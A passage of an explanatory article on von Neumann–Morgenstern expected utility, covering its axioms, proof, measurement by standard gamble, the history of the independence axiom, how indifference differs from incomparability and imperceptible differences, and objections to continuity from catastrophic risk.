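# Contextual interpretations of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and the meaning of indifference

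## Lotteries, axioms and what the utility theorem says

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility measures what a person wants by their preferences among gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced it in 1944. They showed that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each possible outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. When two outcomes get the same number, decision theorists call the person indifferent between them. The contextual interpretation gives that word a narrower sense. Equal numbers mean only that the person would not give up any probability of any other outcome under consideration to have one of the two instead of the other. The person may still like one of them slightly better. Whether a defender of the theory can adopt this reading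 depends on what the theorem assumes and what follows from it.

Averaging is the much older half of the idea. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which a player picks one of two hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven, and valued it at the average, five shillings. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli averaged the utilities of sums of money instead of the sums themselves. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Bernoulli's theory had lost most of its supporters among economists by the early 1940s, and von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it by deriving utilities from preferences.

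### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a complete result that an agent (whoever has the preferences, usually a person) may care about, such as a week in Bangkok or a pair of green socks. A lottery over a finite set X of outcomes assigns a probability to each outcome in X, and these probabilities add up to one. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* uses the more formal term "simple probability measure", which means the same thing when the set is finite. A sure outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability one.

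For any number α between 0 and 1, two lotteries p and r can be combined into a third, the mixture αp + (1−α)r, which gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1−α)r(x). For example, if p is Bangkok for certain and r is an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, their half-and-half mixture gives Bangkok a probability of 1/2 and each of the other cities 1/4. It may help to picture a coin toss deciding which lottery to play, but the theory uses only the final probabilities.

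The relation p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q. Strict preference, p ≻ q, holds when p ≽ q and not q ≽ p. Indifference, p ~ q, holds when p ≽ q and q ≽ p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reads p ~ q in the usual way, as the judgment that the two are equally preferable. The contextual interpretation conflicts with this reading.

### The axioms

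Authors count and word the axioms differently. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) uses three: order, independence and continuity.

The order axiom requires the ranking of lotteries over X to be complete, meaning that p ≽ q or q ≽ p for any lotteries p and q, and transitive, meaning that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. So a traveller who likes Cardiff at least as well as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as well as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as well as Amsterdam, and she can compare any two lotteries over the three cities. If she broke transitivity by strictly preferring Amsterdam to Cardiff, she would willingly swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, ending up where she started with less money. The case for completeness is weaker. It seems reasonable for investment portfolios,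 but the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

Independence concerns mixtures that share a part. In the form that Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, gives it, for all p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.

Suppose one raffle offers a one-in-ten chance of a trip to Cardiff, another offers the same chance of a trip to Bangkok, and the losers of either stay at home. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should prefer the first raffle, whatever she thinks of staying at home, because she is equally likely to stay at home either way.

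People violate independence even though it sounds nearly trivial. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with dollars. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced, in both options, by a 66% chance of nothing, so under independence their preference should stay the same.

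The words "if and only if" also matter. Some statements of the axiom, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, give only the left-to-right direction, which is slightly too weak. Someone might want only that there be some chance of Cardiff instead of Amsterdam. He ranks every lottery that gives Cardiff a positive probability, from one in a million up to certainty, as equally good, and ranks only Amsterdam for certain as worse. His ranking satisfies the one-directional version and all the other axioms, but no averaging can reproduce it, because an average would rise with each increase in Cardiff's probability. The right-to-left direction rules out his ranking. Blume and colleagues rule it out instead by requiring that mixing preserve strict preference and indifference separately.

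Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, limits how far apart outcomes can lie. If p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

In words, some mixture of the best and worst options is better than the middle option, q, and some other mixture is worse. A pedestrian who sees a ten-dollar bill across the road prefers having it to not having it, and prefers not having it to being killed by a car. If she crosses, she accepts a tiny chance of the worst result for a large chance of the best. But many people deny that any chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars. Some authors instead require a single probability at which the mixture is exactly as good as q. Given the other axioms, the two versions are equivalent.

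Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms does not explicitly include independence, as Mongin points out, and they wrote equality where later authors write indifference. The version above descends from work in the early 1950s by Jacob Marschak and by Israel Herstein and John Milnor.

### The theorem

Let u be a function that assigns a real number to each outcome in X. The expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

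EU(p) = p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)u(xₙ).

Moscati gives the example of a five-euro raffle ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a holiday in Greece. If winning the holiday has utility 60,000 and losing the five euros has utility −7, then buying the ticket has an expected utility of 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If not buying has utility 0, the agent should keep the five euros.

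The theorem has two parts. The first is that an agent's preferences among the lotteries over X satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries p and q, p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q). The second is that another function u′ represents the same preferences in this way if and only if u′ = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

It is easy to show that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Independence holds because mixing p and q with the same r, keeping weight α on each, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α, which is positive, so their order doesn't change. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture varies continuously with the mixing weight.

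The other direction constructs u from the preferences. Let b be a best outcome in X and w a worst, with b ≻ w. (If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, any constant function will do.) By continuity, each outcome x has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery p with its matching gamble leaves p's place in the ranking unchanged. The result is a gamble between b and w alone, and its total probability of b is p(x₁)u(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)u(xₙ), the expected utility of p. Independence also implies that the agent prefers whichever such gamble gives b the greater probability, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

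### Measuring a utility

The proof also shows how to measure utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, before von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the three cities. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives Cardiff a probability of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

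That one answer determines many of her other preferences. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has expected utility 0.375, while a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise has 0.4, so she prefers the second if she satisfies the axioms.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, then u′ = 4u + 1 and Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Every permitted rescaling preserves the ratios between differences of utility, and outcomes with equal utility on one scale have equal utility on all of them. Rescaling can change the zero point and the size of the unit, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

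Numbers that record only the order of outcomes cannot be used to compare lotteries by their averages. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery has the higher average. Relabelling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second lottery's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

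Health economists use this method and call it the "standard gamble". In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public to imagine living with seizures caused by a brain tumour. For lasting conditions, respondents chose between ten years in the condition and a gamble between ten years of perfect health and death within a week. Perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the condition's utility is the probability of perfect health at which the respondent is indifferent between the two.

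Hardly anyone can seriously weigh one bad day against immediate death, so the researchers valued a single seizure differently, by chaining two gambles. Respondents first compared a poor but not fatal state of health, the anchor, to a gamble between perfect health and death. They then compared a day with a seizure to a gamble between a day of perfect health and a day in the anchor state. If the anchor has utility H and the respondent is indifferent when the second gamble offers perfect health with probability p, the seizure day has utility p + (1−p)H. The average for the anchor was 0.318. A respondent with that value who was indifferent at p = 0.3 would put the seizure day at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.318, or about 0.52. The study's averages run from 0.522 for a tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizure to 0.607 for a focal seizure in which the patient stays aware.

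Measured equality is less precise than equality in the theorem, where u(x) = u(y) means that the two indifference points match exactly. Robinson and colleagues varied the odds in steps of ten percentage points, so two conditions with true indifference points at 0.96 and 0.99 would look the same in their data.

### What the numbers describe

The function u describes the agent's decisions and need not describe how well the agent's life goes. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him every time he uses it. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced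 utilities differ.

How satisfied people feel does not determine their attitudes to risk either. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) argue that people who use a ten-point scale of life satisfaction evenly, so that the step from 3 to 4 feels as big as the step from 8 to 9, would not necessarily gamble as if the steps were equal.

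Economists debated in the 1950s whether differences in u measure intensities of preference, and mostly rejected the idea. John Harsanyi, who built a defence of utilitarianism on VNM utility, was a prominent dissenter. If someone prefers an even gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes to the middle one, then the best exceeds the middle in utility by more than the middle exceeds the worst, on every permitted scale. But as Mongin explains, comparing intensities takes a further axiom, and the function that axiom yields need not be a rescaling of u.

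The theorem also takes probabilities as known, as they are in a raffle with 10,000 tickets. This assumption does not quite fit a mountaineer wondering about tomorrow's weather, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to agents who must supply their own probabilities. The theorem also treats two procedures that lead to the same final probabilities as the same lottery, so it cannot represent a taste for suspense or a dislike of gambling as such unless the description of the outcomes includes it.

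Every statement of the theorem starts from a given set of outcomes, X. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a finite set of outcomes, and Blume and colleagues use a finite set of consequences. The axioms do not specify what belongs in X, but the choice affects how demanding they are. If X contains only the three cities, continuity is a modest condition on trade-offs among holidays. Once a fatal plane crash is added, the same axiom requires the traveller to accept some tiny chance of the crash in order to have Cardiff instead of Bangkok. An agent can therefore satisfy the axioms on the smaller set and violate them on the larger one. The reverse is impossible, because every lottery over the smaller set is also a lottery over the larger one.

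In practice, the investigator chooses which outcomes the gamble uses. The interviewers in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* could use perfect health and death, or the patient's most and least preferred results of surgery. Chaining, as with the seizures, converts a value from the narrower set of outcomes to the wider one, but the formula is valid only if the respondent satisfies the axioms on the wider set, which includes death.

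## What indifference means in the theorem, and what resembles it

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote u = v to mean that u and v were the same thing. Economists draw an indifference curve through all the bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good, and von Neumann and Morgenstern treated all the points on one such curve as a single thing. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment, the two baskets share one utility, and the axioms are about that utility rather than the baskets themselves.

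Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not settled on what puts two options on the same indifference curve. In a footnote to section 3.3.2, they count someone who cannot state a preference either way as holding the two options exactly equal. Yet in section 3.3.4 they grant that a person may be unable to say either that one option is better or that the two are equally desirable, which the footnote rules out. The theorem assumes, like the footnote, that a person either prefers one option or holds the two exactly equal. They thought that a theory without this assumption was possible and would replace the single utility number with a list of numbers, but they found it more complicated and less satisfactory and did not develop it.

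### Classes of indifferent lotteries

Their use of equality also explains why independence is missing from their list of axioms. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, a "utility" in the 1944 book is a class containing a lottery and everything indifferent to it. The theorem only later assigns a number to each class. The axioms mix these classes with one another, just as one mixes lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this briefly by arguing that, since people can combine imagined events with probabilities, the same must be true of the utilities attached to those events.

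That "therefore" needs an extra assumption. To mix two classes, we pick a lottery from each, mix the two lotteries, and see which class the result falls into. The answer must not depend on which lotteries we happened to pick. Take the traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok and the gamble belong to one class. Mixing Bangkok half-and-half with Amsterdam gives an even chance of either city. Mixing the gamble half-and-half with Amsterdam gives Cardiff a probability of 3/8 and Amsterdam 5/8. If she preferred one of these mixtures to the other, "half of Bangkok's class and half of Amsterdam's" would pick out two different classes, and the operation would make no sense. To rule this out we need, for all lotteries P, P′ and Q and every λ strictly between 0 and 1:

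if P ~ P′, then λP + (1−λ)Q ~ λP′ + (1−λ)Q.

This is the independence axiom, restricted to indifference. Whoever mixes classes has already assumed it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to physical quantities such as mass, and adding masses does depend on a similar condition, that replacing one of two objects on a scale with another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged. But as Fishburn and Wakker point out, experience has settled this for masses, while experiments keep finding violations for lotteries. In their version of Allais's example, most people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. Suppose one of these people is indifferent between the sure $100 million and a 99% chance of $500 million. If we divide both probabilities by 100, she prefers the resulting 0.99% chance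 of $500 million to the 1% chance of $100 million. The two original options are equally good to her when offered alone, but not as parts of a larger lottery.

No one saw where the theory assumed the axiom until 1949, when Norman Dalkey suggested reading utilities as classes of indifferent objects and noted that this would require a further axiom. His remark went largely unnoticed. Marschak and John Nash both published the condition in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, without explaining its absence from the 1944 book. Savage and Milton Friedman had by then claimed that weaker conditions were enough, but Paul Samuelson persuaded Savage otherwise that year. Edmond Malinvaud made the hidden step explicit in print in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their 1953 edition that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered the substance of the axiom.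 They had a point, since their mathematics was correct. Marschak objected that classes of indifferent lotteries are an awkward place to start, because we can observe people choosing among the lotteries themselves.

So indifference in the theorem is a strong claim. If a person shrugs when offered Bangkok or the Cardiff gamble, we learn only about that one choice. When we write u = v, we also claim that either option can replace the other in any lottery over the given outcomes, at any probability, without changing that lottery's place in her ranking. This assumes that indifference is transitive, since otherwise it would not sort lotteries into classes.

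These commitments supply two tests for any apparent tie. The first is whether a slight improvement to one side breaks it, where an improvement is a change that the agent strictly prefers to the original. Any improvement breaks exact indifference. Suppose A ~ B and A⁺ ≻ A. By transitivity, A⁺ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A⁺, then A would be at least as good as A⁺, which contradicts A⁺ ≻ A. Hence A⁺ ≻ B. Lotteries allow improvements as slight as we like. For example, a lottery that gives something better than A with probability one in a million, and A otherwise, is better than A by independence. The second test is whether ties are transitive, so that A must tie with C whenever A ties with B and B ties with C.

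### Options that cannot be compared

The completeness half of the order axiom requires an agent who has no preference between two lotteries to be "exactly indifferent" between them (Lederman 2023). The game theorist Robert Aumann considered this perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory. Like the other axioms, it is inaccurate as a description of people, but Aumann found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons involve situations that the agent will never face, and others are too complex for intuition to settle. In one of his examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. She may be unwilling to name a probability in between at which the two are equally good, and Aumann doubts that rationality requires her to.

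Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that without completeness there is still a utility function that respects the agent's preferences in one direction: if p ≻ q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Let tea have utility 1 and coffee 0, so that a lottery between them has an expected utility equal to its chance of tea. A function that puts cocoa at 0.5 fits the drinker's stated preferences, and so does one that puts it at 0.4. The first gives cocoa the same expected utility as an even chance of tea or coffee, and the second gives cocoa a lower one, though she has expressed neither indifference nor a preference between the two. Equal expected utilities may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of function.

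Later work keeps all the acceptable functions instead of choosing one, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly suggested. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) studies agents for whom p ≽ q exactly when every utility function in some set U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had shown that, with finitely many outcomes, such a set exists whenever the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition. Leonetti extends the result to countably infinite sets of outcomes and proves that it fails for uncountable ones. The representation distinguishes indifference from incomparability, which the completeness axiom rules out. The agent is indifferent between p and q when every function in U gives them equal expected utility, and p and q are incomparable when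 some functions favour p and others favour q.

Suppose the cocoa drinker's set has two functions, which put cocoa at 0.4 and 0.6. An even chance of tea or coffee, worth 0.5, is better than cocoa on the first function and worse on the second, so she has no preference between them. If the chance of tea rises to 55%, the new lottery is better than the old one on both functions. But it is still better than cocoa on the first and worse on the second, so she still has no preference between the lottery and cocoa. Her lack of preference is therefore not transitive, because she has no preference between cocoa and either lottery but strictly prefers the new lottery to the old one.

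Philosophers know this pattern as the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed in different versions. Suppose a graduate has no preference between a career in law and a career as a cellist. She prefers the law career with an extra $500 a year to the same career without it, but she still doesn't prefer law to the cello. If she had been exactly indifferent between the two original careers, the extra $500 would have made her prefer law. Raz treated the pattern as a mark of incommensurability, in which neither of two options is better than the other and some third option is better than one of them but not better than the other.

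A sceptic can answer that the graduate has a preference, or would have one if she knew more, but cannot tell what it is. *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2*, a 2013 post, allows for such cases by distinguishing not caring about a difference from lacking the information to decide. An extra $500 would not resolve her ignorance, so the small-improvement argument does not prove that the two careers are incomparable in themselves. It does show that she isn't exactly indifferent, so the equals sign in the theorem does not fit her attitude. The difference in kind between law and music does not rule out indifference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* observes that everyone grants that apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper with complete preferences can be indifferent between two baskets of them.

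### Differences too small to notice

Ties also arise between options of the same kind when the agent cannot perceive the difference. The economist W. E. Armstrong was among the first to argue that this sort of indifference need not be transitive. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is offered 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. He cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

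Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, replaced the usual ranking with what he called a semiorder. In the simplest case, each option x has a utility u(x), and the agent prefers x to y only when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold. If the difference is smaller, the agent treats them alike. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) presents a recent variant that counts places in a ranking instead of units of utility. An agent of a given type can distinguish two options only if they are at least a certain number of places apart. If that number is two and four options are ranked a, b, c, d, the agent ties a with b and b with c, but prefers a to c.

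The small-improvement test cannot reliably distinguish a threshold from incomparability with a single improvement, but it can with two in a row. Suppose that Luce's drinker notices differences of more than half a cube and prefers less sugar. He is indifferent between a cup with 3 cubes and a cup with 2.7. Reducing the first cup to 2.45 cubes is an improvement he can taste, but the new cup still ties with the cup of 2.7. For a pair near the limit of his perception, the same improvement could have broken the tie. A second noticeable cut, from 2.45 cubes to 1.9, brings the first cup more than half a cube below 2.7, so he prefers it. The same is true in every semiorder with a fixed threshold. If A ties with B, B's utility is at most one threshold above A's. Two noticeable improvements raise A's utility by more than two thresholds, which puts it more than one threshold above B's. The graduate,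 by contrast, might welcome ten raises of $500 in a row and still have no preference between law and the cello.

Thresholds can even be useful to a theory of utility. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, revive Francis Edgeworth's proposal to use the smallest difference a person can notice as a unit. Since everyone has such a unit, it offers a way to compare utilities between people, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not. But using it means giving up the transitive indifference that the theorem relies on.

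| Kind of tie | Does a slight improvement to one side break it? | Is it transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | Always | Yes |
| Incomparability | Often not, even after several improvements | No |
| Difference too small to notice | Not always, but two noticeable improvements in a row do | No |

Only exact indifference sorts lotteries into classes, so neither of the other two can be what equal utility means in the theorem. The contextual interpretation counts two options as tied when there is no preference between them worth sacrificing probability for, and these ties must also sort lotteries into classes.

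### Telling ties apart in people's choices

An ordinary choice experiment offers two options and records which one the subject takes. The record looks the same whether the subject had a firm preference, chose at random or gave up on a hard comparison. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) criticizes surveys that infer people's decision rules from forced choices for this reason, and proposes that respondents report indifference and inner conflict separately. Repeating the question only partly solves this problem. In 1959, Donald Davidson and Marschak considered whether to count every reversal, a over b and soon afterwards b over a, as a sign of indifference, but warned that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive", as *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) recounts. The 2024 study tries to avoid that result by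 searching for the ranking, with ties allowed, that best matches all of a subject's choices together.

Another approach is to let people pay to avoid choosing. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 that someone's willingness to pay a little to postpone a decision shows incomparability. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option will do. In the experiments with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues allowed one group to defer at a small cost and forced another to choose. When the first group did choose, its choices were generally more consistent than the second group's, and a model with incomplete preferences explained the first group's behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

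In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) added a way to report indifference. Students at St Andrews saw 50 menus, each with two, three or four pairs of gift cards worth £20 in total, and could tick as many pairs as they liked. One menu later counted for payment, and a student who had ticked every pair on it received one of them at random, so anyone with a clear favourite had a reason not to tick everything. Students ticked both pairs on 16% of the two-pair menus. The choices of 100 of the 138 students came reasonably close to maximising a utility function, and for 83% of those 100, the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie.

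A further treatment let students tick "I'm not choosing now". Those who deferred on the menu that counted chose at the end and received £2.10 in cash. Those who had already chosen received £2.40 if they kept their choice and £1.20 if they reversed it. Someone who is indifferent between all the pairs on a menu can tick them all and keep the full £2.40, while someone who is undecided may give up 30p for more time.

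What counts as evidence of indecision depends on how we suppose undecided people choose. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok suggested in 2006 that a person who is indifferent between two options always chooses or rejects them together. On their test, she is undecided if she picks the first over the second on one menu and picks the second from another menu that includes the first. Gerasimou notes that an undecided person could also make the choices this test classes as indifference. The ambiguity disappears if people choose only when some option is at least as good as every other on the menu, and otherwise defer. Then a person is indifferent between two options if she always takes or leaves them together, and undecided if she never takes either while the other is available.

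In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) pools both treatments and finds that utility maximisation best explains the behaviour of 33% of the students, and one of two models of incomplete preferences best explains that of another 22%. The rest fit none of the models well. Many of those with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and indecision, in the distinct patterns that the models predict.

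The theorem is about lotteries, whereas the gift cards were sure things. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used people's choices among monetary gambles to estimate their preferences, and paid them according to the estimates. Their method could distinguish incompleteness from indifference, and 39% of subjects expressed incompleteness. Most of the gambles had no stated probabilities, but incompleteness was about as common in those with stated probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes rather than uncertainty about the odds.

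These experiments are better at detecting indecision than at confirming exact indifference. None of Gerasimou's menus tested whether two pairs of gift cards that a student ticked together could replace each other in every lottery. A student who slightly prefers the bookshop card to the coffee card also loses almost nothing by ticking both and letting a random number decide, so her answer looks the same as that of someone with no preference.

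## The objection from indifference across all possible outcomes

Someone who slightly prefers green socks to red may still refuse any risk of death, however small, to have green instead of red. But if death is among the outcomes, anyone who satisfies the axioms must either accept some risk of death for the green socks or be indifferent between the colours. For this reason, Academian (2010), in *VNM expected utility theory*, considers continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as an account of rationality and offers the contextual reading as a remedy.

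### From no acceptable risk to equal utility

Compare red socks for certain with a gamble that gives green socks with probability 1 − e and death with probability e. The gamble has the higher expected utility when

(1 − e)u(green) + e·u(death) > u(red),

which rearranges to

e < (u(green) − u(red)) / (u(green) − u(death)).

If she prefers green to red and red to death, the top and bottom of this fraction are both positive real numbers, so the fraction is positive too, and she must accept any risk of death below it. For example, let u(death) = 0, u(red) = 1 and u(green) = 1.000001. The limit is then 0.000001/1.000001, or 1 in 1,000,001, so she must give up guaranteed red socks for green socks with a one-in-two-million risk of death. A weaker preference for green over red or a greater fear of death would lower the limit, but not to zero.

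Now suppose she accepts no positive e. Then the fraction cannot be positive, so u(green) is no higher than u(red). If she would also accept no risk to have red instead of green, u(red) is no higher than u(green), so the two utilities are equal.

If X contains every possible outcome, it contains the worst disasters, so any preference, whether about socks or anything else, has to count as indifference if it isn't worth the slightest risk of those disasters. Indifference in the theorem is exact, and someone who always chooses the green socks does not seem to be indifferent in that sense.

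The same problem arises with very good outcomes. In Academian's own example, anyone who prefers green socks must be willing to sacrifice some small probability of immortality for them. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of immortality or red socks, and u(immortality) = 1,000,001. On the scale above, she must be willing to lower her chance of immortality by almost one in two trillion if the consolation prize changes from red socks to green.

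### Patients, believers and planners

The sock-chooser violates the first half of the continuity axiom because she rejects every mixture of green socks and death. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a patient who violates the second half because he would accept any mixture of his best and worst outcomes.

Without surgery, Lehmann's patient will die within weeks. Surgery leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. The patient prefers the remaining weeks to immediate death, but a long life matters so much more to him that he would choose surgery at any positive chance of success. If we set the utility of a long life at 1 and of immediate death at 0, the expected utility of surgery equals its chance of success. If the remaining weeks had a utility of even 0.001, he would have to refuse surgery with a one in two thousand chance of success. Since he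 would accept surgery at any positive chance, the weeks must have utility 0, the same as immediate death. Lehmann does not object to patients who would refuse surgery at some sufficiently low chance of success, but denies that a patient who would never refuse is irrational.

Lehmann points out that Pascal's wager has the same structure. The best outcome is a believer's eternal bliss if God exists, the worst is a believer's life spent in error if God does not exist, and a non-believer's life lies in between. If any chance of bliss makes belief the better option, a real-valued utility function must assign the same utility to the life spent in error and the non-believer's life.

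Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, describes the intuition against continuity as widespread. The intuition can concern whole societies as well as individuals. In one of Stefánsson's examples, a social planner can keep a fantastic state of society or gamble on a marginally better one, in which one person lives an extra minute of happy life. If the gamble fails, there is an existential catastrophe, such as the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, the planner should refuse the gamble however small the chance of catastrophe.

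Academian quotes a similar remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he loves life "without limit or upper bound". However large the finite number N, Yudkowsky would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. (A googolplex is a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Academian suggests that Yudkowsky may rank immortality on a scale that takes priority over any preference between finite lifespans.

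### Accepting the trade

A defender of continuity can accept the gamble. Liron, a commenter on Academian's post, asked why a 1/3^^^3 share of a human life should be an insultingly high price for green socks, and called it a bargain. The number 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion threes, far too large to write out in digits. The axiom requires only that some risk be small enough to accept, and that risk can be too small for most people to notice.

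Governments routinely put prices on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used a "value of a statistical life" of $13.2 million in 2023 prices. If a million people each pay $13.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they pay $13.2 million in total and can expect one fewer death. This does not mean that anyone would sell their life for $13.2 million. At $13.20 per one-in-a-million risk, someone who thinks green socks are worth ten cents more than red ones should accept any additional risk of death below 1 in 132 million to get them. The agent in the worked example accepts a risk of almost one in a million, which at the same rate implies that they value green socks about $13 a pair more than red ones.

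An official average cannot show that every person has such a price, or that the price keeps shrinking in proportion to the risk as the risk approaches zero. Everyday behaviour is more direct evidence. People drive without a seat belt or, in Stefánsson's example, go back across the street for a dropped £5 note. But as Stefánsson notes, the possibility of being killed may not occur to them, so they may not be weighing the risk.

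Even if they do weigh it, their behaviour does not show that rationality requires continuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, grant that it may be reasonable to take a tiny risk of disaster for a small gain. But if rationality requires continuity, someone who refuses to take any such risk is unreasonable, and the habits of people who do take such risks cannot establish that. Academian makes a similar distinction, having found no personal values that violate continuity but still asking whether rational agents may have them.

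Arrhenius and Rabinowicz credit Magnus Jiborn with the objection that the losses from refusing small gains to avoid tiny risks add up over time. Suppose someone gets a million offers, each of a dollar for a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing everything. By refusing them all, she forgoes a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that an isolated decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This reply works better for rare offers than for choosing socks, which most people do every morning. Over fifty years, the sock-chooser makes that choice about 18,000 times, so she might as well treat it as a policy. But the objection will persuade her only if 18,000 days in a slightly nicer colour are worth some risk of death to her, and she may say that they aren't.

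The evidence from behaviour is also weak in the case of Stefánsson's planner, because someone who risks her own life for £5 has not shown that she would risk everyone's life for an extra minute of one person's happiness.

### Chains of small trades

Another defence of continuity is that the sock-chooser's other preferences already imply a finite trade-off between socks and immortality. Unknowns, also commenting on Academian's post, argued that if she ranks immortality infinitely above socks, there can be nothing she would trade against both, and no finite series of things that connects them. Unknowns claimed that for real people there is always such a series.

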